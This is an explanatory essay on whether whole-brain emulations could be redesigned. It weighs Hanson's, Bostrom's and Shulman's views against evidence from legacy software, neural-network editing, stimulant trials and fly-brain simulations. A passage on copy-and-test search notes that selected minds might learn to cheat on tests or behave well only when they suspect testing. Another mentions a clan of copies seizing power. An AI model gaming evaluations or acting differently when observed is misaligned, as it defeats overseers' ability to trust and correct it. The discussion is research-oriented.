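# Could whole-brain emulations be heavily modified, or would they keep the human mind's design?

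## What an emulation is, and what Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman expect

A whole-brain emulation, or "em", is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A person could talk to a good one, give it a job and get roughly the work the original human would have done. Nobody has built one. Science-fiction writers have used the idea for decades, and a few researchers have tried to work out what would happen to the world and to the ems themselves if somebody did.

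Three of those researchers set the terms of the debate. Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who wrote a book about a society of ems. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Carl Shulman wrote about ems as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. All three accept that people could copy an em like any other file and run it much faster than a living brain. They disagree about how long ems would keep a human mind. Hanson expects only small changes for as long as ems dominate the economy. Bostrom and Shulman regard emulation as a temporary stage, though neither flatly predicted that engineers would soon rebuild ems into something inhuman.

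### How an em would be made

Bostrom described the usual proposed method for making an emulation in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a 2014 article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze a brain or vitrify it (cool it into a glassy solid), cut it into thin slices, and scan them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the neurons from slice to slice to build a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections. Modellers would then add a mathematical model of how each type of neuron behaves to every neuron of that type, and run the result on a powerful enough computer.

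Making an em requires scanners, cell models and cheap computing. Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that the order in which these technologies mature affects how much warning the world gets. People would see ems coming if computers or scanners matured last, but ems would arrive as a surprise if cell models did.

People could build a brain emulation without understanding how thinking works. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the idea is to port the software in one human brain to new hardware. An emulator for an old games console works in a similar way. If its programmer reproduces the console's chip correctly, the games run, even ones the programmer has never played and could not have written. The builder of a brain emulation likewise has to know how each type of neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not how the brain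 stores a memory or forms a plan. Bostrom agrees that the approach needs "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", though the technology would have to be very sophisticated.

People also disagree about how much detail the cell models need. A critic named Jones objected that computation in living tissue depends on molecules and is random, so a map of neurons and their connections falls far short of the brain's real state. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that randomness is easy to emulate and that most people who believe in ems already expect the scans to record chemistry as well as shape.

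If the builders get all this right, they will have an em that runs and that anyone can alter bit by bit, but nobody will know which alterations would help. Ems could arrive early because building one doesn't require understanding how the mind works, but that lack of understanding would also make them hard to improve.

### Five degrees of change

"Modifying an em" can mean anything from running it on a faster computer to discarding most of it, and much of the disagreement arises because writers have different changes in mind. The scale below orders the possibilities by how far they are from the original person. It relies on the idea of a cognitive architecture, meaning the parts of a mind (memory, attention, drives, reasoning) and how they are connected.

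| Degree of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or cheaper running | Engineers improve the computing; the mind stays as it was | An em that thinks at a thousand times human speed |
| Tweak | A small change leaves the cognitive architecture in place | A simulated dose of a stimulant |
| Part replacement | Someone removes one component, or swaps in other software for it | A simulated version of brain surgery |
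| Redesign | Someone removes, replaces, adds or rewires major parts of the architecture | A worker with no drives except the job |
| Extraction | Engineers take principles from the brain and build a new AI on them | Neuromorphic AI |

Part replacement and redesign differ in how much is replaced, and people will draw the line in different places. The scale doesn't rank the changes by difficulty. Extraction could well be easier than redesign, since an engineer can borrow one good idea from the brain without knowing how the rest of it fits together. For that reason, neuromorphic AI, which uses principles or parts taken from the brain without copying any particular person, is as much a rival to emulation as a product of it. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats emulation and neuromorphic AI as separate roads to human-level AI, alongside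 AI built from the ground up.

### Hanson: a thousand tweaks and a year or two

Hanson puts ems in the top two rows of the table and allows for a little of the third. He writes that ems "cannot be usefully reorganized, beyond a limited set of tweaks", because complex brains remain poorly understood. He argues by analogy with old, tangled software that still runs although nobody can rewrite it.

Hanson uses "limited" to mean more than a handful of tweaks. In his chapter on wages, he considers the point at which employers can choose among 1,000 scanned humans and 1,000 useful mind tweaks. He uses those numbers to mark when competition drives pay down to roughly the cost of running an em, not to limit what anyone will discover, but they show the scale he has in mind. He also expects ems to expand or reduce particular brain regions, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any big human capacity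 completely. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, such as those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals.

Sex is a good test of how much human nature ems would keep, because they don't need it to reproduce and employers have no use for it. Hanson thinks ems will probably be less sexual than people are now, and that some may suppress the urge altogether, as eunuchs did, but he still expects demand for sex and romantic couples to persist. He likewise expects the inclination toward art and parenting to weaken while the capacity remains. He gives partial minds a section in the same chapter as these limits, but mentions merging minds only in a list of variations on his main scenario, alongside quantum computing and stronger global government. His main scenario does include a kind of mind reading, in which two ems put matching brain areas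 into matching states and so pick up the surface of each other's thoughts. This doesn't require changing either em's architecture. In the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, he describes the resulting population as having an unusual average psychology, with almost everyone still near the range of human variation.

Hanson also assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, so em labour will be worth buying for a long time. This looks less plausible now, because AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since 2016. A more recent analysis, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, concludes that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. The assumption also supports his view that ems could be tweaked only to a limited extent. If very capable AI came first, it might understand the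 brain well enough to make changes that human programmers could not.

The other claim is that the em era may last only "an objective year or two", after which something stranger may follow. Hanson gets this figure from economic history. By his estimates, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population every 1,000 years and industrial output every 15, and each of these economies doubled about seven to ten times. If the pattern continues, the next economy would double every few weeks or months. At one doubling a month, ten doublings would take ten months, and another change of era would then be about due. Hanson calls such predictions "clearly fantastic" and admits that they rest on a few data points. They are extrapolations from growth rates, not estimates of how long it would take to learn to redesign a brain.

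Hanson's position is harder to contradict than it looks because the era he describes is so short. A typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human, and Hanson writes that the era may seem like several millennia to the ems living through it. His limit on tweaks therefore has to hold through an enormous amount of research, but for only a year or two by the calendar. A critic who thinks ems would stay human for eighteen months and then give way to something else does not disagree with him about the dates.

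Hanson never treated the limit as permanent either. In the blog post *How Human Are Meditators?*, from about early 2018, he writes that people may someday create ems and "someday later" understand them well enough for substantial modification. His example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that is active when the mind wanders and that people use to think about themselves and others. He suggests that if ems could work well without managing their social image so closely, it might make sense to design them to ruminate much less. He leaves open whether such an em would be an empty shell or would have what expert meditators spend years trying to achieve. Cutting down a whole network goes further than most tweaks, but he had already allowed for shrinking brain regions in his 2016 book, so the post adds to his earlier view more than it revises it.

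### Bostrom: two separate claims

Bostrom's forecast is mostly about the bottom row of the table. He grants that a sufficiently faithful emulation would keep the original person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he thinks it likely that a cruder technique would come earlier and yield "a distorted human-ish mind". Before researchers managed even that, he wrote in The Conversation, their work would "probably" spill over into neuromorphic AI, because AI programmers can also use the knowledge needed to model a brain. On this view, the question of how far people could modify a faithful em may never come up, because neuromorphic AI or a cruder emulation would arrive first. He gave no date, and in the same article he said he had no strong opinion about how long human-level machine intelligence would take.

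His other claim, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), assumes instead that ems come first. He points out that such a world would still face a later transition from ems to AI. That transition would end the dominance of ems whether or not anyone had altered them. The book treats emulation as one of several routes to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes on the book, defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers* reports that Bostrom also thought abrupt progress less likely with emulation than with AI, but it questions whether an em transition would be slower.

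The closest Bostrom has come to predicting redesign is an older essay, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). It explores "some dystopian scenarios" in which unchecked competition keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the forms of life that people value. In one, engineers can supply job skills without the rest of the personality that normally comes with them. That would be at least part replacement, and redesign if they carried it through. Bostrom presented this as a danger worth examining and did not forecast that ems would go that way. He has recently come to think that superintelligence is presumably not far off, which makes it less likely that a world of ems will come first but does not undermine either of his claims about emulation.

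### Shulman: why emulation might not be stable

Salamon put it most boldly in a talk on joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, where she said that emulation "is not a stable state". She argued that if human researchers can design AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human), simulated researchers can do it faster, so a world of ems ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. She added that a single clan of copies might seize power, or competition might wear away human values. Only one of her arguments is directly about altering the em. She conceded that the brain looks "a whole lot like spaghetti code" and was probably not built for modular self-improvement, but argued that if evolution can try variations, so can people, who can then copy any version that works onto all the available hardware.

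In a mailing-list argument in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson also called the brain spaghetti code. Both camps therefore assume that the mind's workings are hard to understand, but they disagree about how much trial and error could change a mind without understanding it.

"Not stable" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because Salamon said the same of the present day. The only states she counted as stable were extinction, totalitarianism and an intelligence explosion, controlled or not, so most of history would count as unstable. She gave the talk to ask whether ems might make AI safer. She suggested that a country with a four-year lead could run its ems a thousand times faster, giving them four thousand years to design precautions. That plan requires ems to remain trustworthy for a very long time as they experience it. She did warn that once people start editing brains they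 "can become inhuman fast", but as a caution about one way of using ems.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes altering an em's software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes, which covers tweaks and part replacement. He expects most such experiments to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise its productivity. Copy-and-test search (altering many copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest) would find those few. Ems who refuse to be deleted make poor subjects for these experiments, so Shulman is interested in what he calls superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members will accept deletion to serve shared aims.

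In unrestrained competition, Shulman wrote, an alteration that raised output could spread even if it risked insanity or changed values, because lineages that refused it could no longer pay for their hardware. Over time, this could lead to a population that earlier humans and ems would have considered worthless. But a superorganism can also resist change by replacing each copy after a short spell of work with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that nobody's values drift. A government staffed this way could restrict experiments on ems, and Shulman thought it plausible that ems would try to coordinate for that reason. He called his account a very brief sketch.

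In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that these gains involve trade-offs. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may have no easy way to merge into one mind with all their adaptations, and an em bred for perfect loyalty would probably lose some other quality, such as mental agility. He has also disputed the idea that fast ems would promptly invent full AI. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that a million ems running at a million times human speed would cost so much that the em economy would have to grow a great deal before anyone could pay for them. He concludes that this leaves time for an em era before full AI.

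The most explosive scenario Shulman has described requires almost no modification of the mind. In a November 2008 post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, he imagines a project that copies its own engineers and has the copies improve the emulation software, so that each gain in efficiency lets the project run more engineers. This process can begin just by making the emulations faster and cheaper to run, which is the mildest change on the scale. Shulman thought ems would probably not arrive before other AI, and his paper on superorganisms is about what would follow if they did.

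## Evidence from old software and trained neural networks

Hanson and Salamon disagree about how far trial and error could change an em, and nobody can test this directly. But software engineers have spent decades working on tangled programs that no living person fully understands, and AI developers now routinely alter neural networks whose inner workings they can't interpret. These systems aren't brains, but they give some idea of how far people can modify a working system without understanding it.

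### Hanson's argument from legacy software

Spaghetti code is a program whose parts depend on each other in so many places that changing one disrupts the others. Hanson told Horgan that ems would inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", including desires that no longer serve any purpose.

He next argues that a brain scan would give an em's owner something like object code, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Programmers write source code, which has readable names, comments and a visible division into parts. A compiler translates it into object code, and most of the names and comments disappear. The em's owner couldn't hope to find the source code, as the owner of an old payroll program might, because nobody ever wrote any for the brain.

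The payroll program's owner then gains very little from being able to change any bit of it, because the few useful changes look just like the rest. Old programs also "rot", in Hanson's term, becoming more fragile and harder to change as people adapt them to new conditions.

In June 2016 Hanson defended the analogy on the Extropians' mailing list against another member, Rafal Smigrodzki. Hanson asked him to imagine dozens of decades-old financial programs that did similar jobs and were available only as object code. He argued that working out a generic financial system from them would be very hard, and that working out a generic brain from scans would be too. But improving one em is easier than that, just as a bank can make its old accounting program run faster without first deriving a general theory of accounting programs.

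Smigrodzki objected that software comes in a bewildering variety of languages and structures, while ems would differ only slightly from one another, and that brains are modular in a way that object code is not. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software, or whether their many parts are all written in the same "language". Smigrodzki also pointed out that old programs come with a few programmers' remarks, while whole scientific disciplines are devoted to describing the brain and would have advanced enormously by the time anyone could build an em. Hanson did not directly reply to this in his message. This may be the best of Smigrodzki's objections, although an em could arrive while the sciences of memory and planning were still far behind.

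Smigrodzki argued that programmers wrote the old financial software in explicit detail, whereas a brain organises itself from a few basic principles that act on generic hardware and local experience. He said these principles take up far less space than the memories they produce, so an engineer would need to understand only the principles. Hanson replied that plenty of real software also learns, usually by statistics. He wrote that anyone given dozens of old statistical programs as object code would have "the same problem", and that the brain might need masses of implementation detail besides its principles.

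Smigrodzki's last example was the brain-machine interface. With a few hundred electrodes and some signal-processing software, researchers can bypass the cerebellum, some deeper structures and the spinal cord, and still move a limb. If such crude equipment can divide the brain usefully, he argued, people with access to every simulated cell could isolate an em's important memories and attitudes and discard the "cruft". Hanson called this one datum, and said the idea of a vastly easier kind of software sounded like wishful thinking. The example shows that people can replace parts near the brain's outputs, and Hanson had already told Horgan that working replacements exist for many of the systems that exchange signals with brains, such as eyes and ears. It is much weaker evidence about the parts in between, where a redesign would have to happen.

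Hanson's later essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* changes the analogy more than he acknowledges. He still describes the brain as a big tangled package, less modular than artificial code, but he now argues that evolution organised it unusually well. Programmers can write a new function in a blank file, but evolution had little spare room in the skull, so it had to keep finding more compact ways to represent what was already there. Hanson sees little sign of rot in the old, evolved systems that people use to learn, though what people learn over a lifetime does make them less flexible with age. On this account, the brain is hard to change mainly because its parts are so interconnected, not because they have decayed. This distinction matters because the evidence on ageing software is mostly about decay.

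### What happens when engineers try to fix old code

Software does decay. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 1998) analysed more than fifteen years of change records for a telephone switching system with millions of lines of code. It described its statistical evidence of decay as "mixed but on the whole persuasive", and the system's developers agreed with it. It also found hints that maintenance done purely to improve the code could slow the decay. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues), another study of a very large, long-lived system, found that the history of changes generally predicted faults better than measurements of the code did. This would make it harder to improve an em by inspecting it, since a brain scan would supply the code without the history.

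Hanson told Smigrodzki that refactoring, which means restructuring a program without changing what it does, is very hard and "has only limited success". It has sometimes worked better than that. In *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan surveyed and interviewed developers at Microsoft and analyzed version histories. They found that a dedicated refactoring effort on Windows 7 was associated with fewer dependencies between modules and fewer defects after release. Even so, 76% of the developers mentioned the risk of introducing bugs or losing functions.

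In *Assessing the Bug-Proneness of Refactored Code*, Ferreira, Arkoh and colleagues (2025) followed 27,450 refactorings in 12 open-source Java projects. Refactored code was less prone to bugs than unrefactored code. Of the 19,622 refactorings done singly, 5.77% touched code that later became buggy, compared with 1.75% of the 7,828 done in combination with others. The rates varied a lot between projects, and developers choose which code to refactor, so the figures don't prove that refactoring prevented bugs. In one of their cases, a Spring Boot developer made a harmless-looking change, moving a few lines into a separate method, but failed to pass along the command-line arguments. Four months later, somebody reported that a configuration file no longer loaded.

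Refactoring looks less beneficial by other measures. Researchers often count "code smells", signs of poor design such as overlong or needlessly complex methods. *Evaluation of Software Quality Through Refactoring Commit-Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that refactoring had a negative effect by this measure in 15.3% of cases in one Python project and 16.6% in another. Cedrim and colleagues had earlier found that fewer than 10% of refactorings removed smells and over 30% added new ones.

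AI agents did not do much better at first. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 51,412 refactorings by AI coding agents and measured quality before and after the 3,907 commits (saved sets of changes) that were explicitly meant as refactoring. The median change in the number of smells was zero. The agents did shrink and simplify some classes (the units that make up Java programs), with the biggest gains coming from splitting up large ones. But they mostly tidied, and their most common operation was renaming a variable. Stronger agents have since replaced these, so this sample is a poor guide to what AI could eventually do with an em.

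All this supports a moderate version of Hanson's claim. Skilled people can reorganise old systems, often profitably, though accidents happen regularly. Hanson now holds roughly this view. *How Does Brain Code Differ?* describes refactoring as expensive but often worth the cost, because it puts off a complete rewrite. In a 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he added that "in the end we usually just throw them away". In a blog reply to Hanson's idea of rot, Lemire (2015) suspected that programmers do some of the rewriting because they find writing code more fun than reading it. He argued that test suites and version control let engineers make software better with each update. He also argued that minds have layers as software does, so a football player can think about strategy without thinking about how to throw.

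The engineers in these studies could read the source code and ask colleagues what it was for, which an em's owner couldn't do. But they were trying to make the program easier to understand while keeping its behaviour the same. Somebody who only wants a more productive em doesn't need to make it easier to understand, and could try a method that software teams don't use on systems such as payroll.

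### Searching without understanding

Shulman and Salamon propose that method, copy-and-test search. Shulman describes the steps roughly as follows.

1. Save an em and make thousands or millions of copies.
2. Alter the copies in different ways, for instance by mimicking a drug, an operation or a genetic change, or by giving each a different education.
3. Measure how well each copy performs.
4. Build the template for the next generation from the best performers, and delete the rest to free the hardware.

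The process then repeats. Most alterations would do harm, as Shulman concedes, but a search can succeed even with a very high failure rate. If one alteration in ten thousand helps, a million trials should yield about a hundred improvements.

Nobody improves old payroll programs this way, probably because conventional programs are brittle, though neither man gives this reason. A random change to the machine instructions tends to crash the program, and the searcher learns almost nothing from a crash. Hanson's essay describes brains as much more robust to local damage. A slightly altered em would more often be slightly better or worse at its job, and a search depends on such small differences. The brain's tangled, redundant design makes it hard to understand, but may also make it easier to improve by search.

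The method does need cheap copies, and it is possible to get a rough idea of how cheap. Suppose researchers want to find alterations that raise output by 1%, and an em's score on a one-hour test varies by about 10% from one test to the next for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Averaging 1,600 tests cuts the random error to 0.25%, small enough for most real gains to stand out from luck. Screening 10,000 alterations this way would take 16 million hours of em time. A thousand ems running a thousand times faster than humans would finish in sixteen hours. (A sensible team would also drop the obvious failures after a test or two.)

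If the benefit instead shows only over a working year of 2,000 hours, the same screening would take the same thousand ems more than three and a half years, longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. Using more ems would shorten the wait but cost more. Copy-and-test search should therefore work best on skills that are quick to score, such as writing code that passes its tests, and worst on traits such as judgement or staying sane over a career.

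The changes must also carry over to other ems. Shulman expects some to work on unrelated ems and others to depend on the quirks of the em that researchers tested. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), Hanson imagines trillions of ems, most of them copies of fewer than a thousand people. In such a population, even a change that suited only one person's brain could work on a billion workers.

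Even a search that takes little compute can get stuck. If each generation keeps only the best performers, the search can't easily find improvements that require making things worse first. Suppose a different way of storing memories would be superior, but only if the processes that write and read memories changed together. An em with only one of these changes would forget everything, and the searchers would delete it. They would settle on a local optimum, a design that no small change improves even though a better one exists. Trying changes in combination helps only a little, because there are too many combinations to test. A list of 1,000 possible tweaks contains nearly half a million pairs and 166 million sets of three. Searchers couldn't find a redesign that needed dozens of coordinated changes unless somebody had a theory to narrow the choices.

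A copy might also score well because it had become ruthless, obsessive or good at cheating on tests, rather than more capable. Shulman would address this by testing loyalty as well as output, using exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. These checks would catch many bad changes, but they would also select for ems that behave well when they suspect a test, which is hard to distinguish from trustworthiness in an opaque mind.

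Hanson has conceded part of the case for search. In *Human Legacies* he expects the em economy to become "gradually more successful at finding useful and larger modifications", though he thinks most would be small. He writes that larger ones would probably come with better ways to separate the brain's parts and better theories of how they work. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy* he adds that ems would try to take emulations apart, and would get further than humans would without them. He also gives a reason to doubt that anyone would want a wholesale redesign early on. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a reply to a review by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, he argues that the mind's existing modules once helped people compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose them than to start again. He and Shulman still disagree, mostly about pace and about how far a search can go before it needs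 a theory.

### What trained networks add

Hanson's remark that learning software would pose "the same problem" as old financial software was about statistical programs from decades ago. Large neural networks are a better test. A short, readable program trains the network, but what the network learns is stored in billions of numbers called weights, which set how strongly its units affect one another. Developers can inspect and change every weight, but for almost any single one they couldn't say what the change would do. In that sense a trained network is as opaque as an em would be. Developers' experience with these networks doesn't fit Hanson's claim very well, though applying it to ems is an inference and has limits.

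Developers often modify trained neural networks. The most common method is fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of new examples. This is how they turn a system that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. They can also prune a network by deleting the weights, or even whole layers, that seem to contribute least. A little retraining then often repairs much of the damage. They can merge two networks that began as copies of the same model and learned different skills by averaging their weights, and the result often has some of both sets of skills. To steer a network without changing its weights, they record its internal activity on two contrasting kinds of text, such as polite and rude. They then subtract the rude activity from the polite and add the difference to the network's activity while it runs. Adding a moderate amount makes its writing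 more polite, but adding too much produces nonsense.

On the scale from faster running to extraction, fine-tuning and steering look like tweaks, and pruning resembles the removal of a part. Merging has no obvious place on the scale. It works best between copies with a common origin, which the members of an em clan would have. Neural networks provide weak evidence that Hanson was too pessimistic about merging copies that have adapted to different tasks. The evidence is weak because brains store what they learn differently.

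So people can make many useful changes to a system they don't understand, and "the same problem" is too strong. But these methods mostly leave the architecture unchanged. Developers who want a substantially different architecture usually design one and train a new network, sometimes using the old network's answers to train it. That looks more like Bostrom's expectation that a new kind of AI would overtake emulation than like a gradual redesign of ems. Training a network on one skill can also have the side effect of eroding others, and narrow training can change its behavior on subjects the training didn't cover.

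The comparison with trained networks is weakest on gradient descent, the procedure that makes fine-tuning so effective. Engineers built these networks for it. It calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats. Copy-and-test search yields only one score per trial and leaves the next change to guesswork, which is an enormous handicap in a system with a billion adjustable numbers. Brains did not evolve to be modified by gradient descent from outside. Their neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, their chemistry acts over anything from milliseconds to days, and nobody has a formula for the error that a whole mind should reduce. Because an em would be software, somebody could try to calculate the equivalent directions of change through the simulation, but the results might not be useful.

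However, an em would have an advantage over an old program because it could learn by ordinary human means. Teaching is the nearest thing to fine-tuning that a brain already supports, and teachers do not need to know which connections to strengthen. Shulman's educational experiments would use this ability. They would probably be the safest part of his search, and they would leave the em with a recognisably human mind, since they could only teach it things that a human brain can learn.

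## Evidence from brains and brain simulations

### Drugs and electric currents

Researchers already alter human brains without fully understanding them, but the gains they have measured in healthy people are small. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 135 results from 23 studies in which healthy adults practised holding information in mind while using it. Some also received a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, and the others received a sham current. The real current added 0.19 standard deviations to performance (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32), enough to move an average person to about the 58th percentile. The effect varied between outcomes by about three times its average size, so the current probably made some outcomes worse. *Modulation of cognitive and motor functions by temporal interference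 stimulation*, a meta-analysis of a newer method that crosses two high-frequency currents inside the head, found a gain of 0.29 standard deviations on cognitive tasks.

Stimulant drugs do no better. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020) tested methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), modafinil and caffeine in a randomised trial. They found a few small benefits on particular tasks, and none from modafinil. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave people the harder task of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. People on methylphenidate, modafinil or dextroamphetamine spent longer and tried more steps than on placebo, but chose items worth less in total. Those who were above average on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa, apparently because the drugs made their search more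 random.

Scott Alexander forecasts that employers will drug their ems, but they would need better drugs than these. The people worth copying would mostly be high performers, the group that did worse in Bowman's experiment. Still, the trials probably understate what changing an emulation could do. A pill reaches the whole brain and much of the body, while an em's owner could change one type of receptor in one region, compare the result with an untouched copy, and undo the change. The owner could also look for an em that responds well, whereas a trial reports an average across participants. Nobody knows whether the gains from several changes would add together. Many stimulants act on the same few chemical systems, so taking two is unlikely to give twice the benefit.

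These studies provide very little evidence about redesign. A drug or an electrical current changes how strongly existing circuits respond, but not the connections between them. Surgeons remove parts of living brains to treat seizures or tumours, but no ethics board would let them rewire a healthy volunteer's brain to see if it helped. Evidence about larger changes has to come from simulated brains.

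### A fly brain in software

Researchers have checked a model of the fruit fly's brain against the living animal more thoroughly than any other brain model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a connectome, or wiring map, of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. Its voltage rises or falls as signals arrive, leaks back towards a resting level, and triggers a pulse if it reaches a threshold. Each pulse raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends on which chemical the first neuron releases, which the team took from existing predictions. They took almost all the model's numerical values from earlier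 research and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

The researchers switched simulated neurons on by making them fire at a chosen rate, and off by stopping them from firing. They turned on the neurons that detect sugar and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Then they silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to find which ones the motor neuron's response depended on. They checked many of the results in real flies, using genetic changes that let them control chosen neurons with light.

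Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% held. That figure slightly overstates the model's predictive ability, because most of the checks came from a screen of 106 cell types, only 14 of which made real flies extend the proboscis. Predicting "no" every time would have scored 87% on that screen. The model scored 95% on it and 84% on everything else. The wiring clearly mattered, though. Sugar activated the motor neuron in every simulation before the team shuffled the connection strengths, but in only one of 100 afterward.

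The model did badly on neurons that inhibit others because all its neurons start out silent, so extra inhibition has nothing to suppress. It also left out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

This work makes an em look less opaque than Hanson supposes. Shiu's team noticed that one group of touch-sensitive neurons connects directly to a neuron involved in grooming but barely excites it. They found three inhibitory neurons that could be responsible. When they silenced these in the model, the signal got through, though they haven't tested this in a living fly. An em's owner could run millions of experiments like that. But the feeding reflex has a known input, a known output and a short path between them, and nobody can identify the equivalents for planning or loyalty.

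### Adding a body

Shiu's model covers only the brain. Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, announced one such map on 3 September, and people were soon posting videos of simulated fly brains playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, checked the code where he could find it and reported that most of the demonstrations had no complete loop from the senses to movement. The simulated fly in the Beat Saber demonstration had learned one track of the rhythm game and hardly used its eyes.

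In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a 172,433-neuron network with Shiu's settings and no training. Their simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas. When they gave each neuron different partners but kept its number of connections the same, the fly reached 18%. When they tested the network without the simulated body, only seven of 15 pathways with known functions met every criterion.

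The brain may have contributed less to the 95% than it seems. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt a published odour-navigation system, apparently this one, and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating, while the network supplied a single number for how attractive the smell was. In the paper's own simulations of a male and a female fly, the wiring produced feeding responses, leg reflexes and some steering signals, but neither fly could stand, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air without extra controllers.

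Muñoz Arias also replaced the simulated muscles with motors and other devices. A reflex that resists a push on the leg survived in 39 of 40 tests. These parts were easy to replace, but they are at the very edge of the nervous system. Smigrodzki's example of brain-machine interfaces had the same limitation.

### Has anyone improved a simulated brain?

The fly modellers were mostly trying to reproduce the animal. A few other groups have tried to get better performance out of biological wiring and have succeeded on artificial tests.

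Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026) came closest to copy-and-test search in *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*. They turned wiring diagrams from six species into small artificial networks and used four search algorithms to adjust the connection strengths, with 1,000 trials per run. The best algorithm found strengths that outperformed the biological ones in all 24 combinations of species and task. The worm network's score for reconstructing past inputs from its current activity rose from 1.39 to 23.91. But one of the weaker algorithms made the macaque network's score worse.

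These networks are far simpler than ems. Only the worm's had individual neurons, while the human one had 83 brain regions. Nobody knows whether a worm with the improved settings could still crawl. Guragain and colleagues also report that searches that started from random strengths did no better than the biological ones, and conclude that evolution's values are an indispensable starting point. That would support Hanson's view, since it suggests that useful designs lie close to the existing one. But the researchers tried random starts only on the memory task, and only with the weakest of their four algorithms.

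In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) compared a fly connectome with randomly rewired versions of it. After training to tell circles from stars, the connectome got 64% right and the rewired versions got 70%. Random networks still did better after the team cut their total wire length to match the fly's. The real wiring outperformed only the random versions that also kept the fly's mix of short and long connections.

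This is the best evidence so far that redesign could be worthwhile. Long connections use an animal's energy and are hard to grow. In an em, a long connection is one more entry in a table, although signals between distant chips take time. An engineer could therefore ignore a constraint that has shaped every brain. However, the team retrained the connection strengths for each task after rewiring, and did not need to preserve anything else the fly could do. Minnick's shuffled fly, which was not retrained, mostly failed to find the odours. Random rewiring would presumably remove an em's memories and skills as well as its inefficiencies.

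Other groups have kept even less of the animal. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, Cho, Kang and Kim (2026) kept the pattern of connections, discarded their strengths and trained the network to add numbers with sums up to 100. It got 92.8% of unseen sums right, against 67.9% for rewired versions. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a fly connectome to control a simulated body. On the sharpest turns, the body's heading was off by 8.3 degrees, compared with 13.9 for a standard neural network with more adjustable numbers. *Biological Processing Units* (2025) describes a fly larva's connectome recognising images and solving chess puzzles without rewiring, and leaves improving it to future work. All three are cases of extraction, the bottom row of the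 scale, because the result is an AI with some of a fly's structure.

Nobody has yet taken a model that behaves like an animal and made it better at something while keeping the rest of its behaviour. The nearest case is a repair to Minnick's network, in which far too many neurons responded to smells. The team fixed this by cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They knew what response to aim for because other researchers had measured it in real flies. Somebody trying to build a better-than-human emulation would have no such measurements to aim for.

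### How far the field has got

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the whole field. Shiu is a co-author. The table combines the report's findings with neuron counts from its web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring maps | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About ten complete | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
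| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, tracing under way | Mostly single circuits, such as eye movement |
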